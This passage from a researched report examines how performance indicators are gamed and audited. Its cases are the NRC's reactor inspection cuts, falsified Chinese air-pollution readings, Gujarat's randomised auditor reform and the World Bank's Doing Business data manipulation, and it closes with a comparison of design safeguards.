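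Staff estimate that operators had identified about 20 per cent of white findings over the previous decade. Not counting these findings gives operators a reason to look for their own faults, just as American aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. But it could also hide a plant's decline if the operator keeps finding serious problems that it caused. Staff also expect disputes over who found a problem first.

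The case for no longer adding up white results is weaker. Staff argued that each finding should receive attention in proportion to its own significance, and that since 2015 no plant had reached column 3 by accumulating whites. Crowell voted against the change and replied in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that this could mean the rule was working. Abolishing a rule that no plant has triggered for a decade also saves very little while plants are doing well. The change would matter mainly when a plant gets worse, which is when the larger inspection would be useful.

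In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Nieh (2025) supported the change and argued that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program". Nieh, who now chairs the Commission, trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline, but resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen signs of the corrosion without recognising them. The Union of Concerned Scientists had praised the process partly because a white indicator could warn of poor performance before it became dangerous.

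### Fewer inspections

The larger change came on 25 March 2026, when the Commission approved a plan to cut baseline inspections. Staff had proposed reducing them from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245 at a typical site with two reactors, a fall of 38 per cent. They noted that inspection hours had fallen by only about 7 per cent since 2000, while performance had improved far more. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls this comparison somewhat misleading because hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The proposed cut is 48 per cent when measured from that peak.

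Staff wanted to concentrate on inspections that found serious problems. Of the 84 findings worse than green, 65 per cent were discovered through equipment failures, investigations of events or resident inspectors' follow-up work. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. One procedure, which examines how plants find and fix their own problems, had produced 972 findings in ten years. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the procedure's large team inspection, held every two years, so staff proposed to abolish that inspection.

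Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, explained why such figures can understate an inspection's value. Engineering inspections are meant to catch equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings are minor. If inspectors find a weak pump before an emergency, the finding is recorded as green, and nobody can observe the accident that the repair may have prevented. Crowell made a similar argument for the team inspection, which checks whether a plant's system for correcting problems works. These arguments are sound, but they could justify almost any inspection, so they do not establish how many hours are enough.

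The Commission kept the team inspection but made it smaller and less frequent. Engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and staff proposed cutting them to 175. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 25 March approved the 175-hour inspection but only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, 79 per cent less than before. Crowell and Marzano had both wanted it to remain annual. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the overall reduction as 38 per cent and says effective oversight will continue, with two resident inspectors at every plant.

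Staff listed disadvantages of their plan, including that inspectors might miss hidden design faults and take longer to notice declining performance. Based on survey data and industry performance, they also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse.

### Less checking of the indicators

In June 2025 staff planned to begin with the first full review of the indicators since 2006, hoping that better indicators would show which inspections the NRC could safely drop. Industry representatives replied that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, and staff abandoned the full review and chose to look at indicators one by one. Crowell called this "a missed opportunity". Cutting inspections first makes the NRC more dependent on indicators that are almost always green.

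The NRC is also ending its separate procedure for verifying the figures plants report. Staff said that inspectors using the procedure had found few violations, and that very few errors had moved a reactor to another column. Inspectors will now check figures as part of other work and will have more freedom to choose which ones. This record is reassuring, but plants compiled those figures knowing that inspectors would check them. English hospitals, by contrast, reported waiting times with little routine auditing, and some falsified them.

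Under another change, inspectors will generally document a problem only if it has had an actual effect, such as making safety equipment unavailable. If a fault reduces a safety margin but the equipment still works, they will class it as minor, though the plant must still correct it. Supporters expect the new rule to be more consistent. The head of one NRC region formally dissented. Crowell warned that some problems would now appear only in the plants' own records, and Marzano asked the NRC to include information in its public inspection reports about how plants corrected them.

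Fewer inspections and a higher threshold will reduce the number of findings, even if nothing changes at the plants. Someone who mistook that fall for better performance could use it to justify further cuts. The NRC plans to assess the changes by December 2028, and the Commission has said it could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Scrams and accident precursors would be better evidence for that assessment than findings, because they depend less on how hard inspectors look. But they are rare, and a fault like the one at Davis-Besse can grow for years without causing a scram.

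In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effects of its reforms. The agency has also suspended some of its regular self-assessment. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC met 12 of its 17 standards for running the oversight process. Most of the failures followed a government shutdown, but seven resident inspectors' offices were also less than 90 per cent staffed while the NRC was preparing to give resident inspectors more of the work.

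## Pollution readings in China and Gujarat

American nuclear plants calculate their own indicators, and nobody knows how much the figures would change if someone else calculated them. Researchers have come close to measuring this effect for pollution. China's central government took air quality reporting away from city officials, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. In both places, reported pollution was higher when the people who wanted a low figure had less control over it.

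### Blue-sky days

Large Chinese cities began publishing a daily air pollution index in 2000. They calculated an index for each of three pollutants and published the highest of the three. The government called any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day".

China's central government graded 113 cities on their environment every year, and the results affected officials' chances of promotion. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned the full 20 points for air quality if more than 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, meaning days with an air pollution index of 100 or less. It earned none if the share was below 30 per cent, and its score rose linearly in between. Each extra blue-sky day in that range was worth about a tenth of a point, while a day with an index of 101 earned nothing, the same as a day at 400.

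For *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang obtained unpublished daily readings for these cities from 2001 to 2010. They focused on PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide), the pollutant behind about 74 per cent of the days that missed the standard. They looked for a gap just above the cut-off, like the one in English ambulance times just after eight minutes.

Cities could also gain blue-sky days honestly, for example by temporarily closing factories. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would produce more days below the cut-off but not an abrupt gap above it, because pollution also depends on the weather and officials cannot control a whole city's air precisely enough to keep it just under a limit.

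Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious gap in 61 cities, about 55 per cent of those tested, though the number varied somewhat with the test's settings. The test would have flagged about six by chance alone. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing had gaps but Shanghai did not. The gaps almost disappeared when they repeated the test at concentrations where officials had nothing to gain from falsifying readings, which supports their interpretation. But 26 cities had gaps for sulphur dioxide, although it caused less than a tenth of the missed days and so gave officials much less reason to falsify its readings. Either some cities falsified them anyway, or the test flags cities with honest readings more often than it should.

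An earlier study of 37 cities, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, also found a break at 100. It used the published index, which can create breaks of its own because the formula for converting concentrations into index values changes at certain levels. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the concentrations themselves.

They also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. In nine pairs, the two cities' reported pollution differed by more than chance would explain, mostly on clear days with little wind. Officials may have preferred to falsify readings on clear days because residents would not believe a report of a blue-sky day during thick smog. This evidence is weaker than the gaps, since neighbouring cities can differ for reasons the weather data do not capture.

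A city could falsify its daily PM10 average by discarding readings from its dirtiest hours and blaming faulty equipment, because the rules required only 12 hours of data. If the concentration was 100 micrograms per cubic metre for half the day and 240 for the other half, the true average was 170, but the city could report 100.

The gap test shows how confident one can be that a city manipulated its data, but not how much it manipulated. Like the ambulance test, it would miss a city that lowered every reading by the same amount. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated the scale of manipulation near the cut-off. They estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days a year were manipulated.

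### Automatic reporting

In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles from its own monitor. The readings usually showed worse pollution than the official statistics did, and public distrust of the official figures grew. China tightened its air quality standards in 2012 and then automated its monitoring network.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied the automation of 654 air pollution monitoring stations in 123 cities. Previously, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them to the central authority, which did not validate them. Afterwards, stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the system raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed. The stations kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10, so a change in reported PM10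 could not have come from a better instrument.

The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after each city's switch, allowing for trends, season and weather. Real pollution varies from day to day, but a change in how a city sends its data would not cause it to jump. The cities also switched at different times, because one group had a deadline of 1 January 2013 and the other of 1 January 2014, and some cities moved early.

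After automation, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the new average. This suggests cities had been leaving out roughly a third of their PM10. Greenstone and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the later data and used it to estimate earlier pollution from satellite and weather records. By that estimate, cities had left out a little over a fifth.

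Satellites can estimate pollution from the amount of sunlight that particles block, and local officials cannot alter these measurements. Neither the satellite data nor the readings from US consulates in five cities jumped when cities automated their monitoring, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

Greenstone and colleagues considered several other explanations. Cities might have chosen a convenient date for the switch, but those that waited for the deadline had a larger jump, of 57 micrograms. Both deadlines fell in winter, when pollution in China is worst, so the researchers compared the first group with similar cities that had not yet automated. Reported PM10 in the first group stayed 24 to 32 per cent higher over the following year. The new system required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but they found that this change alone did not produce the jump.

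The readings for other pollutants fit the explanation that officials had falsified the readings that affected their scores. PM10 determined the daily index more than 90 per cent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data to analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. Understatement was greater in poorer and more polluted cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities. The two results may be compatible, because the gap test detects changes to days near the cut-off, while automation exposed understatement at any level. Richer cities may have adjusted a few borderline days, while poorer ones lowered their figures at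 all pollution levels.

The study measures the effect of the reform as a whole. Real-time transmission, central checks, stricter data requirements and wider publicity took effect together, so the results don't show which mattered most. The study also found that online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, but the cause is unclear for the same reason. People may have learned that their own city's air was worse than officials had admitted, or they may have heard more about pollution in general.

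### Tampering after automation

Sending readings automatically makes them harder to change afterwards, but it does not prevent tampering with the air that enters the monitor. In February 2016 a monitoring station in Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, an official used the move to obtain the station's key and memorise the password to its monitors.

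Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that four government employees tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times in February and early March. On 12 of those occasions, the head of the district's monitoring unit stuffed cotton padding into the samplers, so the monitors correctly measured air that had already been filtered. Officials sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became too low, then put it back when pollution rose.

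That December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitors a crime, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), but the tampering continued. Li (2018), in *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*, describes trucks spraying water near stations in Jiangxi and Henan provinces, which can lower the readings. The environment ministry ran those stations and admitted that officials who interfered with monitoring did not face effective punishment. These cases do not show how common tampering was.

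The central government had meanwhile tried to remove local officials from the stations altogether. In late 2015 it hired six private firms to operate nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations from 2016. It assigned each firm to cities in several provinces and paid the firms itself, so no city paid for its own monitoring.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines contracts that local environmental bureaus awarded to the six firms, mostly for additional monitoring outside the national network. After the reform, the chance that a city gave its own monitor a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, against a starting rate of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

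After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell by about 3 to 5 per cent, while satellite estimates showed no significant change. Local authorities also became less likely to penalise factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, compared with factories farther away. They had less reason to clean up the air around a monitor if its operator would report a lower figure anyway.

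Cities chose whether and when to sign these contracts, so this is a weaker test than the automation dates. Fisman and colleagues looked for changes in reported pollution before the contracts and found none, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. But a real fall of a few per cent would be hard to detect in satellite estimates, which are much less precise than ground readings. If the effect is genuine, it is far smaller than the understatement that automation exposed. Automation therefore seems to have solved most of the problem in the cities where data had been false, although the cities then found a way to influence the new monitors.

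### Auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat had a similar problem with its factory auditors. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visits three times a year to take pollution readings, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules included some safeguards, such as letting an audit firm work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and allowing the regulator to revoke a dishonest auditor's licence.

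Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these safeguards had little effect (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they made four changes:

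- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

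Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, but the colleges found only 41 per cent within it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range.

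The table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared, in both air and water. Its figures follow from their statistical estimates.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit on re-measurement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors in the reformed group still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

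Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. This could explain part of the difference under the usual system even if the auditors reported honestly. But plants in both groups knew when their auditors were coming, so advance notice cannot easily explain why the reform reduced the difference so much, and it does not explain why auditors charged less than the cost of taking the readings.

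Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed system. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few unusually dishonest firms, caused the difference.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

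The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. This matches how the regulator punished violations. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, it closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to bring severe penalties for a plant slightly over the limit, and more accurate reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

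Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on assumptions about how much harm pollution does in Gujarat, which the experiment did not measure.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show what any of them would achieve alone. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which hints that the bonuses had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately, and something else could have changed then. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. This worry seems reasonable, since cities in China began awarding contracts to their new monitors soon after the monitors took over.

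### Readings and judgements

Pollution is relatively easy to audit because a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of equipment. Emissions vary, so one disagreement means little, but an auditor whose readings are repeatedly lower than the second technician's is probably at fault. Many other audits require a judgement, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances.

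Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the client hires them. There is some evidence that this also applies to judgements. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

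The remedy is harder to apply elsewhere than the diagnosis. If two competent accountants disagree about the value of a doubtful loan, a repeat audit does not show which is wrong. A bonus for agreeing with the second accountant would reward auditors for predicting what a typical colleague would say, and an auditor could lose money by reporting something others had missed.

Random assignment is also more expensive when an auditor needs months to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, although this would give clients more time to win them over.

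Some judgements can eventually be checked against events, as when a highly rated borrower defaults, but a judgement that a serious accident is unlikely may go untested for decades. An overseer could still assign auditors at random and pay them from a common pool, but it would lack the repeat measurements that exposed false reports in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have changed much there without such monitoring, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept reporting what their clients wanted.

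## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank, which lends to and advises governments, used to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. The ranking, called Doing Business, led many countries to change their laws. The Bank had a conflict of interest similar to that of the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the factories they measured. The governments it ranked also own the Bank, and some bought its advice on how to improve their rank. The Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from their own managers.

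### From a model firm to a rank

The Doing Business team sent questionnaires about an imaginary company to local experts, many of them lawyers. They asked questions such as how long it would take to register the company or connect it to the electricity grid. Because the company was the same in every country, differences in the answers were supposed to come only from differences in the rules. An outside panel pointed out in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) that the company varied by topic. It made ceramic flower pots in the tax questions and ran a hotel in the bankruptcy questions.

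More than 15,000 experts contributed, but they were spread over about 190 countries and ten ranked topics. For a typical topic, about one country in seven had only one or two respondents.

The team then converted each of 41 measures to a scale from 0 to 100, using the formula 100 × (worst − country's figure) / (worst − best), where "worst" and "best" are reference values. It averaged the measures within each topic, then averaged the ten topic scores with equal weight and ranked countries by the result.

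Suppose the worst time to register a company is 100 days, the best is 0, and a country cuts its time from 20 days to 10. Its score for that measure rises from 80 to 90. Time is one of four measures in its topic, so the topic score rises by 2.5 points and the overall score by 0.25. Even a gain that small could change a country's rank, because many countries had nearly equal scores. In one edition, a change of just under a point moved China seven places.

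The Bank began publishing Doing Business data in the early 2000s and, starting with the 2006 edition, ranked all the countries it covered. A 2005 staff paper explained that politicians and journalists easily understand a single rank, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

### How governments responded

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that by 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Russia planned to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted to move the country from 130th to 50th and later to 30th, and he set up a domestic ranking so that Indian states would compete too.

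Governments believed that investors paid attention to the ranking. Doshi and colleagues tested whether it influenced them by asking 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed country. All of them received the same four economic facts. Those who also read that the country ranked 30th were more willing to recommend investing than those who read that it ranked 130th, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. But a rank of 30 did not clearly help compared with no rank at all, so the ranking seems mainly to have hurt countries near the bottom. The effect is probably smaller in real decisions, where investors have much more information.

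Countries with reform committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Each of their reforms also moved them about twice as far up the ranking, which suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the rank. The two groups had similar incomes and starting ranks, but governments already keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee.

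Doshi and colleagues also looked for a change across all countries after the full ranking appeared. The cost of starting a business and the number of procedures fell slightly faster than the existing trend, though the statistical evidence is weak. They found no clear change in the trend for the number of days or the minimum capital required. The Bank had already been publishing the data for several years, so any effect of the ranking itself is hard to isolate. The ranking probably sped up reform, but by less than one would think from governments' speeches about it.

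### Rules on paper and in practice

The Bank also runs Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers of real firms about their experience. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the two sources in over 100 countries, using the time needed to get an operating permit, get a construction permit and import goods. Firms reported much shorter times than Doing Business did, and firms in the same country often reported very different times. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by the same researchers, contrasts "deals" with "rules": where governments cannot or will not enforce strict regulations, what happens to a firm depends on the deal it can reach with officials. Alfaro and colleagues cite Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's finding that the two sources' figures for the time to start a business were almost uncorrelated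 across countries.

Suppose the law requires 100 days of paperwork, but well-connected firms get a permit in 10 days and others in 60. If the government cuts the legal requirement to 70 days, the country's score rises, even though no firm was taking that long. Simpler rules might still help firms without connections, because *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), a study of Africa, found that more burdensome rules leave more room for deals.

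A low correlation across countries does not show that reforms failed, since the two sources could be accurate about different things. A more direct test is whether firms' answers to the Bank's survey change when their country's score improves. Sandefur and Wadhwa report in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that improvements did not reliably predict any such change. The survey therefore gave the Bank something close to an audit measure for part of its index, but the Bank left it out of the ranking.

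### Chile

A country's rank could also change because the Bank changed its method. Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th from 2006 onwards, falling under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and rising under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in The Wall Street Journal. He said the "integrity" of the process behind the changes of method was indefensible, according to the Oakland Institute's copy of the article, *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*.

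In the blog post *Doing Business*, Romer recalculated the ranking using only measures available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. Chile fell 5 places in the recalculated ranking, compared with 21 to 23 in the published rankings. Romer also withdrew any suggestion of political manipulation.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run Doing Business, replied in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) that other countries had reformed more than Chile. Over four editions, Chile made two reforms, Mexico eight and Colombia six. This explains some of Chile's fall in the ranking, but Romer's recalculation also reflects other countries' progress on the measures it covers, and it shows a drop of only five places.

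The Bank commissioned an audit, *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), which found no manipulation in the raw data for Chile and 12 other economies in three editions. Morck and Shou judged that each major change of method had a sound justification. Many of the changes added measures of quality, such as how well a country regulates building safety, partly in response to critics who said that the index rewarded having fewer rules. But the changes also moved countries' scores when nothing in those countries had changed. Morck and Shou suggested publishing a second set of indicators with a fixed method.

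Sandefur and Wadhwa also thought a conspiracy unlikely, and found that the gap between published and recalculated ranks was much smaller for most other countries. They objected that staff could see how a new method would affect each country before adopting it. They argued that staff would surely have reconsidered a change that put Chile first. This can bias a method without anyone intending it, because people look for mistakes mainly in results that surprise them.

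### China in the 2018 edition

The audit of Chile's data had not covered the 2018 edition, published in October 2017. In 2020 staff reported that someone had altered data in that edition and the 2020 edition. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened.

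In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that their country's rank did not reflect its reforms. In the draft ranking, China fell from 78th to 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, asked the team to test how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's. China would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. The team then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have raised other countries too.

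Finally, a few managers looked for individual figures they could plausibly question, and changed three. One concerned a Chinese law on loans, which experts had disagreed about. The changes added nearly a point to China's score and returned it to 78th. As at Dallas–Fort Worth, where managers chose between radar readings, room for judgement made it easier to reach a convenient answer.

The investigators concluded that Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, had pressed for the specific changes. They found no proof that Kim had ordered any improper change, but thought his aides were probably doing what they believed he wanted. They did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, since governments often lobbied the Bank about their ranks.

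All three officials disputed parts of this account. Kim told the investigators that aides might have mistaken a wish to be kept informed for an instruction. Djankov denied any role in revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and building records contradicted his denial. Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, denied asking Djankov to get involved and disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe cites undue pressure* (2021). The Fund's board reviewed the matter that October, said the evidence did not conclusively show that Georgieva had acted improperly, and kept her in the post.

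### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

The 2020 edition also listed the countries that had improved most. The draft ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues found that Djankov, by then a director, told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. Staff checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Djankov said the request came from two senior officials responsible for the region, who denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place.

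Djankov also suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but on Djankov's orders it left out reforms in three areas. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and dropped off the list of top improvers. Djankov maintained that this was the right decision. An unwritten rule allowed the team to hold back suspicious reforms, though some staff had never heard of it. Without written procedures, staff uneasy about an order had no clear rule to point to, and outsiders could not easily tell a legitimate correction from manipulation.

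The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), shows how few changes were needed. Each edition drew on about 490,000 data points, and staff reported nine irregular changes across the two editions. Five of the nine had gone through the team's three-stage review. Of 15 staff interviewed, nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. They had not reported it earlier because they feared retaliation. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost both their jobs and their right to stay in the United States.

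On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report.

### Pressure from owners and customers

The United States, a major funder of the Bank, also influenced the index, but more openly. Alfaro and colleagues report that the Bank removed an indicator of labour rules from the ranking after complaints from unions, governments and the International Labour Organization, and pressure from the US Congress. In March 2020 the Bank's president promised the US Treasury an outside review of how the index treated tax rates. A congressional committee said this was part of an agreement on US support for new capital for the Bank's private-sector arm.

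The critics had a good case, because an index that rewards low taxes doesn't measure what the taxes pay for. Two earlier reviews had also advised dropping the tax measure, but the Bank had refused. It agreed to another review of the question as part of a deal over new capital. The panel then advised keeping the data on tax rates but no longer ranking countries by them.

The Bank also had an interest in good results. It had cited Doing Business to support $15.5 billion of lending, and a client's rise in the ranking suggested that the Bank's advice worked. Bloomberg (2021) reports that the panel called paid advice on improving a country's rank "an apparent conflict of interest" and recommended ending it.

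The panel wanted to keep the data but drop the overall score and rank, as a 2013 review had recommended. Management had rejected the idea then, partly because it believed the report would lose influence without a ranking. The investor experiment suggests that management was right, but the same influence made the ranking worth manipulating. In the draft, China's score had risen but its rank had fallen. If the Bank had published scores without ranks, Kim's aides would have had much less reason to worry.

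### Business Ready

The Bank launched a replacement, Business Ready, in 2024. It gives separate scores for a country's regulations, its public services for firms, and how efficiently the two work in practice. The Bank publishes no overall rank. Lawder reports in *World Bank launches new business climate survey* that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one category in the first edition.

Business Ready combines expert questionnaires with Enterprise Surveys, so a government that changes a law without changing how officials behave should gain less than under Doing Business. The Bank also publishes the underlying data, a methodology handbook and a manual of procedures and safeguards, so outsiders can reproduce the results. Reproducing them would expose an unexplained change to a calculation, but would be less useful against pressure on the judgements that go into the data, such as how to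 score an ambiguous law.

Surveying firms takes longer than consulting a few lawyers. The first edition of Business Ready covered 50 economies, and the second, published in December 2025, covered 101. The Bank planned to reach 164 by the end of 2026 (azranking.az, *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services*), still fewer than Doing Business covered.

Some governments have used the separate scores to look for problems. MyJoyOnline describes a meeting in Ghana where officials, business leaders and Bank staff discussed why the country scored 72 for financial services but only 34 for market competition. Overall ranks have also reappeared, though the Bank did not produce them. A Philippine newspaper report, *PHL to 'do more' after 53rd rank in B-READY report* (Alberto, 2026), gave the country's rank in its headline, and the finance secretary responded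 by promising further improvements.

Bank management had once defended its ranking by arguing that someone else would produce one anyway. The panel accepted that this might happen but thought an outsider's ranking would matter less to the Bank and its clients. Such ranks are also hard to compare between editions while the Bank is still adding countries. If 63 more economies join the existing 101 and a third of them score higher than the Philippines, the Philippines will fall from 53rd to 74th even if its own scores don't change.

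## Design features that kept indicators informative

Eight design features recur across the six groups of cases, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some of it comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat. Some comes from natural experiments, in which researchers study a change they did not control, such as China's automation of its pollution monitors. The rest comes from case histories, which have no comparison group.

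| Feature | Cases in its favour | Cases that show its limits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit measure | NAEP exposed Kentucky's inflated scores, and the crime survey cast doubt on police records | NAEP is imprecise for a single state, and some police forces over-recorded once inspectors graded them | Mostly case histories, but also one part of the Gujarat experiment |
| An instrument outside the measured party's control | Automation in China and independent payment in Gujarat made reports more accurate | Chinese cities gave contracts to their new monitors | Experiment and natural experiment |
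| Reports for learning kept apart from penalties | American controllers reported thousands of events missing from official records | An ATSAP committee refused to retrain a controller after a serious error, and Welsh ambulances without penalties did not improve | Case histories in favour, a natural experiment against relying on it alone |
| Inspection alongside numbers | Police inspectors found that forces had left out 19% of reported crimes | Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw acid deposits and did not recognise the danger | Case histories |
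| Several measures in place of one score | Separate Business Ready scores drew attention to weak competition in Ghana | English hospitals had several targets, and one still neglected follow-up eye patients | Case histories and economic theory |
| Limits on what people can predict about the test | NAEP gives each pupil part of a large question pool, and Gujarat's repeat readings were unannounced | Unwritten rules at Doing Business gave managers room to alter results | Case histories, but also one part of the Gujarat experiment |
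| Recorded changes of definition | Statisticians could attribute much of the rise in recorded violence to better recording | Changes that auditors thought justified still moved Chile's rank | Case histories |
| Planned revision or retirement | A new ambulance standard removed the eight-minute cut-off | The NRC abandoned a full review of its indicators, and the FAA's new target improved when staff recorded more minor events | Case histories, none with a retirement date set at the start |

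### Biases in the cases

Notorious failures are over-represented in the evidence on indicators. Falsified ambulance times attract inspectors and journalists, but hardly anyone writes the history of an indicator that worked for ten years without trouble. It is hard to tell from failures alone which design features matter. Suppose that 100 indicators have no audit and 20 have one, and that a tenth of each group fail badly. A collection of the failures would contain ten unaudited indicators and two audited ones. A reader might blame the missing audits, although both groups failed at the same rate.

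There is also a bias in the other direction, because some apparent successes are probably failures that nobody could detect. Kentucky's reading gains, for example, would have looked like a success if NAEP had not existed.

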